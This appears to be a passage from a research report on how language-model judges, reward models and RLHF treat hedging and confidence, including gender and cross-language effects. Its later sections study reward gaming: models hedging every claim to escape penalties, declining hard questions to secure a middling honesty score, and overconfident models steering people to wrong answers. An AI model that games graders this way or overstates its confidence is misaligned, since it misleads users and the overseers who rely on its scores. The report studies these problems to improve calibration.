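Hedging had a small weight compared with harmfulness (5.37) and the correctness of the final answer (3.94). But the model includes several attributes that mean nearly the same thing, such as hedging, qualification and uncertainty expression. This type of regression tends to divide the weight among such attributes, so expressions of doubt could matter more in total than any single weight suggests.

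Cao and colleagues removed the signs from the weights for all 87 attributes before averaging them, so these figures also don't show whether judges like or dislike hedging. A weight of 0.57 could mean that most judges slightly favour hedged responses, that most slightly disfavour them, or that they are split. The same is true of confidence, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the penalty in EMBER.

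In a separate table, the original sources had labelled the more confident response as better 65.2% of the time and the response with more hedging as better 54.3% of the time. These labels came from people, other models or the answers to test questions, so they are not the judges' own choices. They also don't prove that the people or models who supplied them liked confidence, because responses that sound confident may be right more often.

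Cao and colleagues report a positive average weight for calibration. When they fitted all the judges' choices to one shared set of attribute comparisons, calibration was among the three largest positive weights for nine of the 19 judges in that analysis, and the largest for six. Many of these judges therefore favour responses that seem to express the right amount of confidence.

Judges often disagree about which response is better calibrated. Those who chose different winners agreed on this only 62.4% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Agreement about hedging was the same whether or not judges chose the same winner. The difference makes sense because a judge can spot "I'm not sure" just by reading, but must know how strong the evidence is to tell whether the phrase fits.

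A judge may also pick a winner first and then rate that response as better calibrated. Alternatively, judges may first disagree about calibration and choose different winners as a result. The figures fit both explanations. Either way, a judge's rating of calibration is weak evidence that a text is calibrated.

Separating the two steps also suggests a way to correct a judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights from the labels in each source. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer who found that a judge penalized hedging could use this method to reduce that weight directly, whereas a rubric names the attributes that matter but leaves the judge to decide how much each one counts. But weights learned from labels will reproduce the preferences behind those labels, including any preference for confident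 text.

### Hedging in judged arguments

EMBER's texts are answers to questions, and none of JudgeProfile's 17 sources is a collection of arguments. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) come closer to scoring arguments in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, where language models defended their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas had no clearly preferable answer, so the judges graded how well each model defended its position, not whether its verdict matched a key.

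Nine models each gave a verdict with reasons. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy, and asked the critical questions that argumentation theorists associate with that type. After the model answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored whether the claims in its defence were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and a person settled the disagreements. Both judges were also among the nine models tested.

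Most failures were on the last criterion, which the researchers call grounds or sufficiency. They counted four kinds of qualifying words in the defences: modal words such as "might", expressions of personal doubt, contrasting words such as "however", and limits on frequency or scope. They then compared the defences that scored lowest on this criterion with the rest. Failure was associated with hedging but not with the length of the defence, so length doesn't explain the result here, though it could on ChangeMyView.

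That doesn't prove that the judges penalized the words themselves. As in the collections of online arguments, hedges may be more common where the case is weak. The criterion also gives the judges a reason to mark down hedged answers, since arguing that lying to a patient "might" prevent distress gives less reason to lie than showing that it would. On a truly unclear dilemma, "might" can still be the most accurate word, and a judge scoring for firm grounds will then rate an honest defence below an overconfident one. Henselmans and colleagues did not add or remove hedges, so they can't tell which of these explanations is right.

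Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed the wording of research papers, which are a kind of argument. Their judges were newer than EMBER's and also penalized hedges, but nearly all of the added hedges were unnecessary.

Neither study tests whether a judge would penalize a "probably" that fits the evidence. EMBER's nine combinations could test this if researchers replaced the right and wrong answers with a strong and a weak argument for the same claim. If a judge chose the stronger argument when both were plain, but the weaker one when researchers added a fitting "probably" to the stronger, the hedge would have caused the wrong verdict.

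## Gender, language and culture in hedging, and how scorers treat them

When a language-model judge marks down "probably" for every writer, people who hedge often lose more points. If some groups hedge more than others out of habit or courtesy, they will score lower even when their evidence is just as good. How much lower depends partly on how much the groups actually differ in their hedging.

### Do women hedge more than men?

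In 1973 and 1975, the linguist Robin Lakoff proposed that women speak more tentatively than men because they hold a subordinate position in society. Her examples included hedges, expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure if this is right"), tag questions and intensifiers, much like the powerless style that O'Barr's team found in court. Lakoff admitted that she was largely speculating and asked other researchers to test the idea.

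*Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies of adults in face-to-face conversation, with 3,502 participants. Women were more tentative than men by 0.23 standard deviations. For hedges such as "I guess" and "kind of", the gap was 0.15. If hedging follows a bell curve in both groups, this means a randomly chosen woman hedges more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time. The overall gap fell to 0.12 when the researchers dropped the most extreme 20% of the samples.

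The gap was largest for intensifiers such as "really" (0.38), which don't always express doubt. However, the differences between types of tentative speech could be due to chance.

The setting made a bigger difference, as the gaps for all tentative speech show.

| Setting | Gap | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations over 10 minutes | 0.37 | 10 minutes or less | 0.19 |
| Undergraduates | 0.31 | Other adults | 0.10 |
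| Research laboratory | 0.28 | Elsewhere | 0.09 |
| Groups | 0.43 | Pairs | 0.18 |

Researchers recorded all the undergraduate samples in a laboratory and three quarters of the others outside one, so it is impossible to tell whether the participants' youth or the laboratory setting widened the gap. The difference between groups and pairs was only borderline significant.

Lakoff's explanation implies that the gender gap in tentative speech should be wider when women talk to men than when they talk to each other. Leaper and Robnett found no significant difference, but only five samples came from same-gender conversations. They conclude that women's tentative speech reflects sensitivity to other people more than a lack of assertiveness. However, they had reasoned that sensitivity would produce a wider gap in pairs than in groups, and they found the opposite.

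How tentatively men and women write also depends on the topic. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes a study in which Nicholas Palomares asked people to write e-mails. Men and women were equally tentative on neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant. Palomares concluded that some topics make people think in terms of their gender, and that they become tentative when the topic doesn't fit their gender. If so, the choice of essay question could widen, close or reverse the gap in hedging between male and female students.

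### Reactions to tentative men and women

Even if men and women hedge about equally often, listeners may react differently to a woman's hedging than to a man's. Carli (1990), in *Gender, Language, and Influence*, observed pairs of people discussing a topic on which they disagreed. Women were more tentative than men only when they were talking to men. Carli then played 120 people the same persuasive message, read by a man or a woman in a tentative or an assertive style. Tentative women influenced men more than assertive women did, but influenced women less. Men were equally influential in both styles.

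In *Gender, Language, and Social Influence*, Reid, Palomares and colleagues (2009) played 267 people a recording of a woman. The researchers led some listeners to think of her in terms of her gender and others in terms of her college education, and found that men's reactions depended on how they thought of her.

Bongiorno, Bain and David, in *If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!*, repeated Carli's design more than twenty years later, with speakers in leadership roles. In one experiment, 167 people read a politician's speech on climate change. In the other, 66 people listened to a student advocate argue for a 25% rise in tuition fees. The results of the three studies differ sharply.

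| Study | Men hearing or reading a tentative woman | Women hearing or reading a tentative woman | Tentative man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carli | More influenced than by an assertive woman | Less influenced | No difference |
| Reid and colleagues | More influenced if they thought of her as a woman than as college-educated; in the latter case, the assertive style worked better | No evidence of a difference | Not tested |
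| Bongiorno and colleagues | Less influenced | Less influenced | No difference |

Bongiorno and colleagues argue that attitudes have changed, so that people now accept assertive women but hold it against women leaders if they sound unsure. The speakers' different roles could also explain the results, since Carli's speakers were students and listeners may expect more firmness from a politician. In Reid and colleagues' study, men's reactions changed with how they thought of the speaker, so opposite results can occur without attitudes changing over decades.

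The experiments by Bongiorno and colleagues are also small. The one on tuition fees had about 16 people for each combination of style and speaker's sex, and the effect on influence was only just significant. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a difference between male and female listeners. Their tentative speakers said "um" and "ah" as well as "probably", so the penalty can't be attributed to hedging alone.

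Participants in Bongiorno and colleagues' study rated tentative speakers much lower on qualities such as confidence and forcefulness, and the speaker's sex made no difference to these ratings. They also liked women less and agreed less with their proposal when the women spoke tentatively, but did not penalize tentative men in either way.

A teacher can avoid this double standard by grading essays without names, but doing so does not remove a penalty that applies equally to everyone's hedges.

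### Hedging conventions across languages

Languages differ in how sure their speakers usually sound. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reviews research suggesting that English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", Japanese speakers routinely use weaker ones such as "maybe", and German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones more often. The research includes comparisons of scientific writing in English and Chinese, popular science in English and German, and book reviews in English and Japanese.

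Students may carry these habits into a second language. A Japanese speaker might hedge more in an English essay than her classmates, and a German speaker less. This is only an inference from how people use their first languages. Students also learn English conventions from teachers and textbooks, and a writer who knows few English hedges may repeat "I think" or leave her claims unhedged.

Rathi and colleagues tested whether language models follow the same conventions. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. The prompts contained ten sample answers, half sure and half unsure, and the models had to include an expression of certainty in each answer. Speakers of each language then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong.

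GPT-4o's wording broadly matched the conventions. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The raters agreed only loosely on the categories (between 0.26 and 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and agreed least in Mandarin, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

To find out how people respond, the researchers recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did half the task in each language, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices in both. They left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak expressions in it.

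The bilingual speakers relied on Japanese answers with any marker, including hedges, more than on English ones. People who often hear mild hedges have good reason not to take each one as a sign of doubt. In French and German, people relied on weak and moderate expressions about as much as in English.

The researchers then estimated the danger of strong wording by multiplying two rates:

risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

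| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Risk | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The two rates come from different questions, and the formula assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. It also leaves out how often the model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers. If it did so in fewer than about 27% of its Japanese answers, the risk from strong wording would be lower per answer in Japanese than in English.

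The experiment still shows why one interpretation of a hedge won't fit every writer. If a scorer treats a Japanese speaker's habitual "I think" as an English reader would, it will probably overestimate her doubt.

### How an equal penalty produces unequal scores

A scorer can put a group at a disadvantage without knowing who wrote anything. It only has to penalize something that the group does more often. With a fixed penalty for each hedge, the difference between two groups' average scores is

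gap = penalty per hedge × difference in hedges per 1,000 words × length in words / 1,000

Suppose a scorer grades 500-word texts out of 10 and takes off 0.1 points per hedge, and that two groups write equally good texts apart from their hedges. The rates for men and women come from a 2020 study of job interviews by Arnell, which *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* cites. Women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.32. Women hedged more often with verbs such as "think" (10.95 times per 1,000 words, against 6.96 for men), while men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs. The last row of the table uses invented rates for two groups with different conventions.

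The last column shows how many people in each group would score at least 8, which might be the cutoff for a scholarship. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 and that the group that hedges less averages 6 after the penalty.

| What the scorer penalizes | Hedges per 1,000 words | Points lost | Gap | Share scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hedges, men and women | 20.3 and 22.1 | 1.02 and 1.11 | 0.09 | 9.1% and 8.2% |
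| Hedging verbs only, men and women | 7.0 and 11.0 | 0.35 and 0.55 | 0.20 | 9.1% and 7.1% |
| All hedges, two invented groups | 10 and 20 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.50 | 9.1% and 4.8% |

When the scorer penalizes all hedges, men and women both lose about a point, and the gap between them is less than a tenth of a point. The gap doubles when the scorer penalizes only "I think" and similar verbs, even though it is then penalizing fewer words. An audit therefore has to find out which hedges a scorer reacts to, as well as how many each group uses. Large differences in convention matter much more, especially near a cut-off. In the last row, an average difference of half a point almost halves the share of the second group that wins a scholarship.

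Which groups gain or lose points depends on how the scorer treats hedging. If a scorer deducts a fixed amount for any hedging, however many hedges a text contains, men and women would lose about the same amount here, because nearly every 500-word text would contain a hedge. If a scorer rewards hedges, as the formula from the high-school essays would, the groups that hedge more gain, so Japanese speakers might benefit and German speakers might be at a disadvantage.

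Unequal scores between groups aren't always unfair, because one group may have weaker evidence. A scorer could try to allow for habitual hedging by guessing a writer's background and discounting the hedges accordingly, but it would then be judging individuals by their group's average habits.

### What audits of scorers have measured

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* comes closest to measuring how much hedging disadvantages a group. It used GPT-4o to write hedged versions of answers to 100 interview questions, and seven language models scored simulated interviews of ten questions each. The models scored the hedged answers about 20% lower and also judged competence differently. Llama 3.3 70B praised 5 of 11 confident candidates for clear understanding, but none of the 11 hedging ones.

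The researchers see this as a risk for women, but they did not score any real answers by men and women. They inferred the risk by combining the penalty with hedge rates from other studies. In the interview rates above, men and women differ by less than two hedges per 1,000 words, so a large penalty for a heavily hedged answer doesn't imply a large gap between men's and women's scores.

Some of the penalty for hedging may also be deserved. The researchers tested instructions meant to reduce the bias, including pairs of answers that a judge should rate equally, such as "I know how to use Python and SQL to analyze datasets" and "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL to analyze datasets". But a recruiter could reasonably read the second as claiming less skill. The instructions helped with some models, but in others the preference for confident answers persisted or grew.

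Audits of essay scorers have compared groups of real students but not how those students hedge. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o grade 5,592 essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 corpus. In a separate session, they had it predict each student's gender and whether the student was a native English speaker.

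GPT-4o guessed gender for only 8% of the essays, and about 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed the language background of nearly all students, with an average accuracy of 82% across the six essay topics. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, at 92%, because few of the students were non-native speakers. GPT-4o did better than that rule only on distance learning, the topic with the most non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time and the rule would have been right 75% of the time.

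GPT-4o's grades were about equally accurate for boys and girls. Among students whose language background it had guessed correctly, its grades were about 0.21 points further from the human grades for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. This doesn't show that non-native speakers lost points, because the measure treats grades that are too high and too low alike. It also doesn't prove that the model reacted to the students' background, since essays that are easy to recognise as non-native may contain more language errors, which could make them harder to grade. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not differ significantly by gender or first language.

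None of these audits measured how many points a group loses because of its hedges. That loss is an inference from separate findings about who hedges and which scorers penalize hedging. Researchers could measure it with a collection like the one in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), which audits a language model on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The collection has 1,100 essays from each of 11 first-language groups.

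Researchers would first compare the model's grades with human grades for each group at each level of English. Then editors would remove the hedges that the evidence didn't call for, and the model would regrade the essays. If this raised one group's grades more than another's, the difference would be the part of the gap that comes from hedging.

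## From ratings to training: how a taste for assertive text affects calibration

A scorer that marks down hedges won't change how people write unless they find out. But developers train language models to produce text that scores well, so a small preference for assertive wording among raters can become a strong tendency in a model's writing, even if its claims are no better supported than before.

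Developers usually make this adjustment through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on raters' choices, then adjust the text generator so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. They usually limit how far the generator can drift from its starting point.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

Suppose raters compare pairs of reports on the bus lane that are identical except that one says the lane shortened commutes and the other says it probably did. The raters choose the version without "probably" 60% of the time.

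In the usual method, which Puri and Prakash (2026) set out in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a reward model gives each text a number called its reward. The chance that raters choose text A over text B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Training adjusts the rewards until this formula matches the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters prefer one answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

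For a common form of the last step, theory gives the result that training would reach if it ran to the end. It multiplies the starting probability of each text by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

The number β sets how strongly training holds the generator to its starting point. If β is 0.1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the flat version by about 58. A generator that began with an even mix of flat and hedged reports would write the flat version 98% of the time after training.

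| Raters who choose the assertive text | Reward gap | Assertive texts after training, β = 1 | Assertive texts after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

When β is 1, the generator reproduces the raters' split. When β is 0.1, even a preference too weak for most rating studies to detect has a large effect. Real training often stops before reaching this result, so the table shows how a preference can grow but not how much it grows in any particular system.

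The formula also assumes that all raters share the same preference, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A 60% preference could arise if one rater in five always chose the flat version and the rest chose at random. The reward model would learn the same gap, and the generator would produce the flat version 98% of the time, even though most raters had no preference.

To see the effect on calibration, suppose the generator makes 100 claims. Half have strong evidence and are true 90% of the time, and half have weak evidence and are true 60% of the time. At first, the generator states 90% of the strong claims flatly but only 10% of the weak ones, so 87% of its flat statements are true. After training with the 60% preference and a β of 0.1, it states nearly all the strong claims flatly and 87% of the weak ones. Only 76% of its flat statements are now true, although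 the claims and the evidence for them have not changed.

This happens because the raters in the example like unhedged wording equally for strong and weak claims. If they could see the evidence and preferred a hedge on weak claims, training would teach the generator to hedge those claims.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters often can't see the evidence, or don't check it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how well crowdworkers judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. In their first experiment, overall quality scores fell most when a model refused a request, and much less when it made factual errors.

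They then gave the models hidden instructions to write more or less assertively. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the texts' quality, marked their errors and rated their assertiveness. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the unassertive texts than in texts written without a style instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the unassertive ones. The unassertive texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

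Across all the texts, quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. The researchers note that they can't tell which caused the other, since a good answer may sound more assertive. The tasks may also have favoured assertiveness, because a hesitant product description is usually a bad one, whether or not its claims are true.

The experiment provides little evidence about appropriate hedges. To elicit low assertiveness, the researchers told models to be cautious and defensive, and to write as though they did not know the subject. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under this instruction. The researchers left refusals out of their main comparison of errors, but the remaining texts still came from models told to sound ignorant rather than to match their wording to the evidence.

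Hosking and colleagues also compared how assertive models sounded when raters judged them equally good. Llama 2 13B, which its developers had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded the most assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

### From preference data to reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference in four public datasets used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters chose texts with hedges 9% less often than plain texts, and 8% less often than texts with boosters. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, but not in favour of boosters.

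If the 9% difference means that plain texts win about 52 of every 100 such comparisons, the formula with a β of 0.1 would turn an even mix into 72% plain text. The texts in these datasets differ in much more than hedges, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse. A reward model trained on the data would still learn to associate hedges with losing.

The reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedges much more than the raters had. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with short answers in 30 common wordings. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, boosted answers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. According to the formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers means that the plain answer should win more than 99% of the time. Short answers leave a reward model little to judge besides the wording, which may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues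 found the same order for language-model judges.

A reward model can also learn to favour style at the expense of content. Puri and Prakash trained one on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair gave sound advice, and the label always favoured the politer one. Before this training, the reward model never scored harmful advice above sound advice in 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 9.5% of them. Politeness is different from confidence, but training a reward model to favour assertive answers might have a similar side effect.

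In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed only the confidence stated in each response. They took nearly 3,000 pairs from a benchmark in which one response is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response. High confidence scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that its developers had trained directly on pairs of better and worse responses and that can also score texts.

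| Comparison | Result | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response against worse one, no confidence stated | Chose the worse response | 8% | 25% |
| Better response with high and with low confidence | Chose high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response with high and with low confidence | Chose high confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Better response with low confidence, worse one with high | Chose the worse response | 59% | 36% |

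It is reasonable to choose high confidence for the better response but a mistake to choose it for the worse one, as ArmoRM did 87% of the time. A confidence score was enough to make ArmoRM choose the worse response in most pairs.

Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a major benchmark at the time. They used questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and put an expression of uncertainty before some answers. All five models scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong answers significantly more often than not. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

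Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. That order suits questions with a known answer, but it doesn't always suit arguments. When the evidence is mixed, "the lane probably shortened commutes" can deserve a higher reward than "the lane shortened commutes."

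### Models before and after training

If reward models penalize hedges, generators should use fewer of them after training. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to express their certainty as they answered multiple-choice questions. Versions without RLHF used more hedges than boosters, while versions with it used more boosters. Across nine chatbots from 2023, answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The markers carried some information about accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with boosters were wrong.

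Leng and colleagues compared models before and after training on preference data. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the models gave a wide range of scores before this training and mostly high scores afterwards.

Higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration, because training can also make a model more accurate. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, for two models on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The error rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. It often rose more when some of the training requests also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored stated confidence directly.

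*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) measured how often five recent open models hedge without being asked. The study used 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, so a hedge was a useful warning, but most wrong answers had no hedge. The models hedged wrong answers about as often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) as when it was complete (22.3%).

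The figure for unhedged errors is probably too high by this report's definition of a hedge, because Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They did not compare models before and after training, so their results can't show whether RLHF caused the missing hedges.

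Misplaced confidence affects how people read a system's later answers. Zhou and colleagues had people play a game with 50 questions about capital cities. For each question, players saw an assistant's answer, decided whether to rely on it or look up the capital, and then learned whether they had chosen well. In one group, boosters always marked correct answers and hedges always marked wrong ones. In two other groups, the assistant misused its markers five times during the first 20 questions.

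| What the assistant did wrong | Good decisions, first 20 questions | Good decisions, last 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% over all 50 questions | 97% over all 50 questions |
| Five wrong answers with boosters | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

People recovered from the unnecessary hedges as soon as the assistant used its markers properly. They did not fully recover from the overconfident errors, and they began to rely on some hedged answers even though hedged answers were always wrong. The groups had only 25 people each, and the researchers dropped the lowest scorers to remove careless players. In a separate test without feedback, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones. Training that removes hedges can therefore make a model sound sure even if it adds no boosters.

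### Changing the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to stop training from rewarding high confidence regardless of quality. In one, they retrained the reward model on copies of the same response with different confidence scores, labeling the high-confidence copy as better when the response was a preferred one and the low-confidence copy as better when it was a rejected one. The retrained model chose high confidence for the worse response 38% of the time, down from 94%, and was about as good as before at telling better responses from worse ones.

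The other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a response, finds the reward for what is left, and then adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the stated confidence:

adjustment = 2 × (reward − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

If a response scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 30% subtracts 0.4. If it scores one point below average, these effects are reversed.

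This formula penalizes confidence in poor responses, but it doesn't reward honest confidence. If a response has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below, the expected adjustment is 0.4 × (confidence − 0.5), which is highest when the generator states 100% confidence rather than 60%. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering common-sense questions with step-by-step reasoning. The third column gives the chance that a random right answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

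| Version | Calibration error | Right answers told from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.193 | 0.616 | 71.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.177 | 0.629 | 73.6% |
| Ordinary training, with requests for confidence | 0.265 | 0.562 | 71.9% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.156 | 0.579 | 73.5% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.117 | 0.605 | 71.9% |

Both remedies reduced the calibration error, but neither made confidence a better guide to which answers were right than before reinforcement learning. They moved this model closer to Ana, who gave every claim the same 60%, than to Ben, whose readers could tell which claims to trust. A version of the remedy for models trained directly on pairs of better and worse responses did better. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, it raised a Mistral model's figure in the third column from 0.53 to 0.72 and cut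 its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.19.

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal computation so that hedging had less influence on the reward. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers before it computes the reward. The researchers averaged these lists separately for answers such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" and answers such as "The answer is 12", then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents hedging, which they removed from the list for each new text.

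Afterwards, all five reward models penalized hedges less. They still rewarded plain answers more than hedged ones on questions where they could pick the right answer, but they rewarded hedged answers more on questions where they couldn't. Training a generator on such rewards would encourage it to hedge on questions the reward model can't answer correctly. Those may not be the questions the generator can't answer correctly, and neither model's errors measure how strong the evidence for an argument is.

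Developers can also teach hedging without a reward model. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to the same question and measures how often they contradict each claim. A program adds a hedge that fits the level of agreement, and the developers train the model on the result. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time learns to state it firmly, even if that answer is wrong.

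### Confident machine persuaders

Language models already write persuasively, and some of their success may come from sounding sure. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers and human persuaders could earn bonuses.

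Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was wider when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than when it argued for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of questions right, while quiz takers got 55.1% right on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

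The researchers counted certain words in the chats to find out why. Claude hedged less than the human persuaders, but the amount of hedging did not predict success. Claude also used more extreme words, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words convinced more people. The extreme words statistically accounted for about 1.4 points of the roughly eight-point gap. However, Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders, and the researchers warn that the extreme words may stand in for features they did not measure.

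A second study weakens the case that confident wording persuades. DeepSeek v3 used even more of these extreme words than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first study. Neither study shows that training on human ratings caused the confident style, because both models were told to persuade.

People also became harder to persuade over the ten questions when a model argued for wrong answers. For Claude, their agreement with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, and 60.5% of the time afterward. People similarly lose trust in confident advisers whose mistakes come to light.

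Style could also distort people's verdicts on debates between AI systems, which developers might use for training. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Changes such as added jargon, fallacies or extra length shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. The study did not vary how confident the debaters sounded, so it does not show that confidence sways judges.

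### Hedging to avoid being marked wrong

Training can also make a generator hedge too much if the grader looks mainly for errors. "The bus lane may have had some effect on some commutes" is almost impossible to prove wrong, so a generator that loses points only for false claims can raise its score by writing sentences like it.

Suppose a grader gives one point for each true claim and takes one away for each false claim, unless the claim is hedged. A writer who is 90% sure of a claim can expect 0.8 points for stating it flatly and 0.9 for hedging it. Hedging never lowers the expected score, so a writer who wants the highest score should hedge everything. If a true hedged claim earns only half a point, hedging gives a higher expected score only when the writer is less than two thirds sure.

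*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with this problem in image captions. When a judge gave each caption a single overall score, training quickly reduced invented details, but the captions became shorter and left out more of what was in the picture. The paper's method instead has a judge compare the caption with a reference caption, claim by claim, and check each difference against the image. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite statement.

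The training also penalizes phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B". The number a caption can contain without penalty depends on its length, and each further phrase cuts the remaining reward by the same percentage.

The judge considers whether a hedge fits, but the penalty applies either way, so a caption of a blurred photograph could lose points for an accurate "possibly". A similar penalty on arguments would bring back the raters' bias against hedges, unless the grader also had the evidence and checked each hedge against it.

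Another approach is to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 0, it should always guess. If λ is 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if λ is 100, only when it is more than 99% sure. This makes the penalty for an error explicit, but a model that is 70% sure can only give the answer or withhold it, and a good argument often needs something in between.

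Some grading instructions do penalize confident errors more than unconfident ones. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs a judge to score honesty from 1 to 5. A confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, an unconfident and entirely wrong answer gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. However, a model could reliably get a 3 on difficult questions by declining to answer them.

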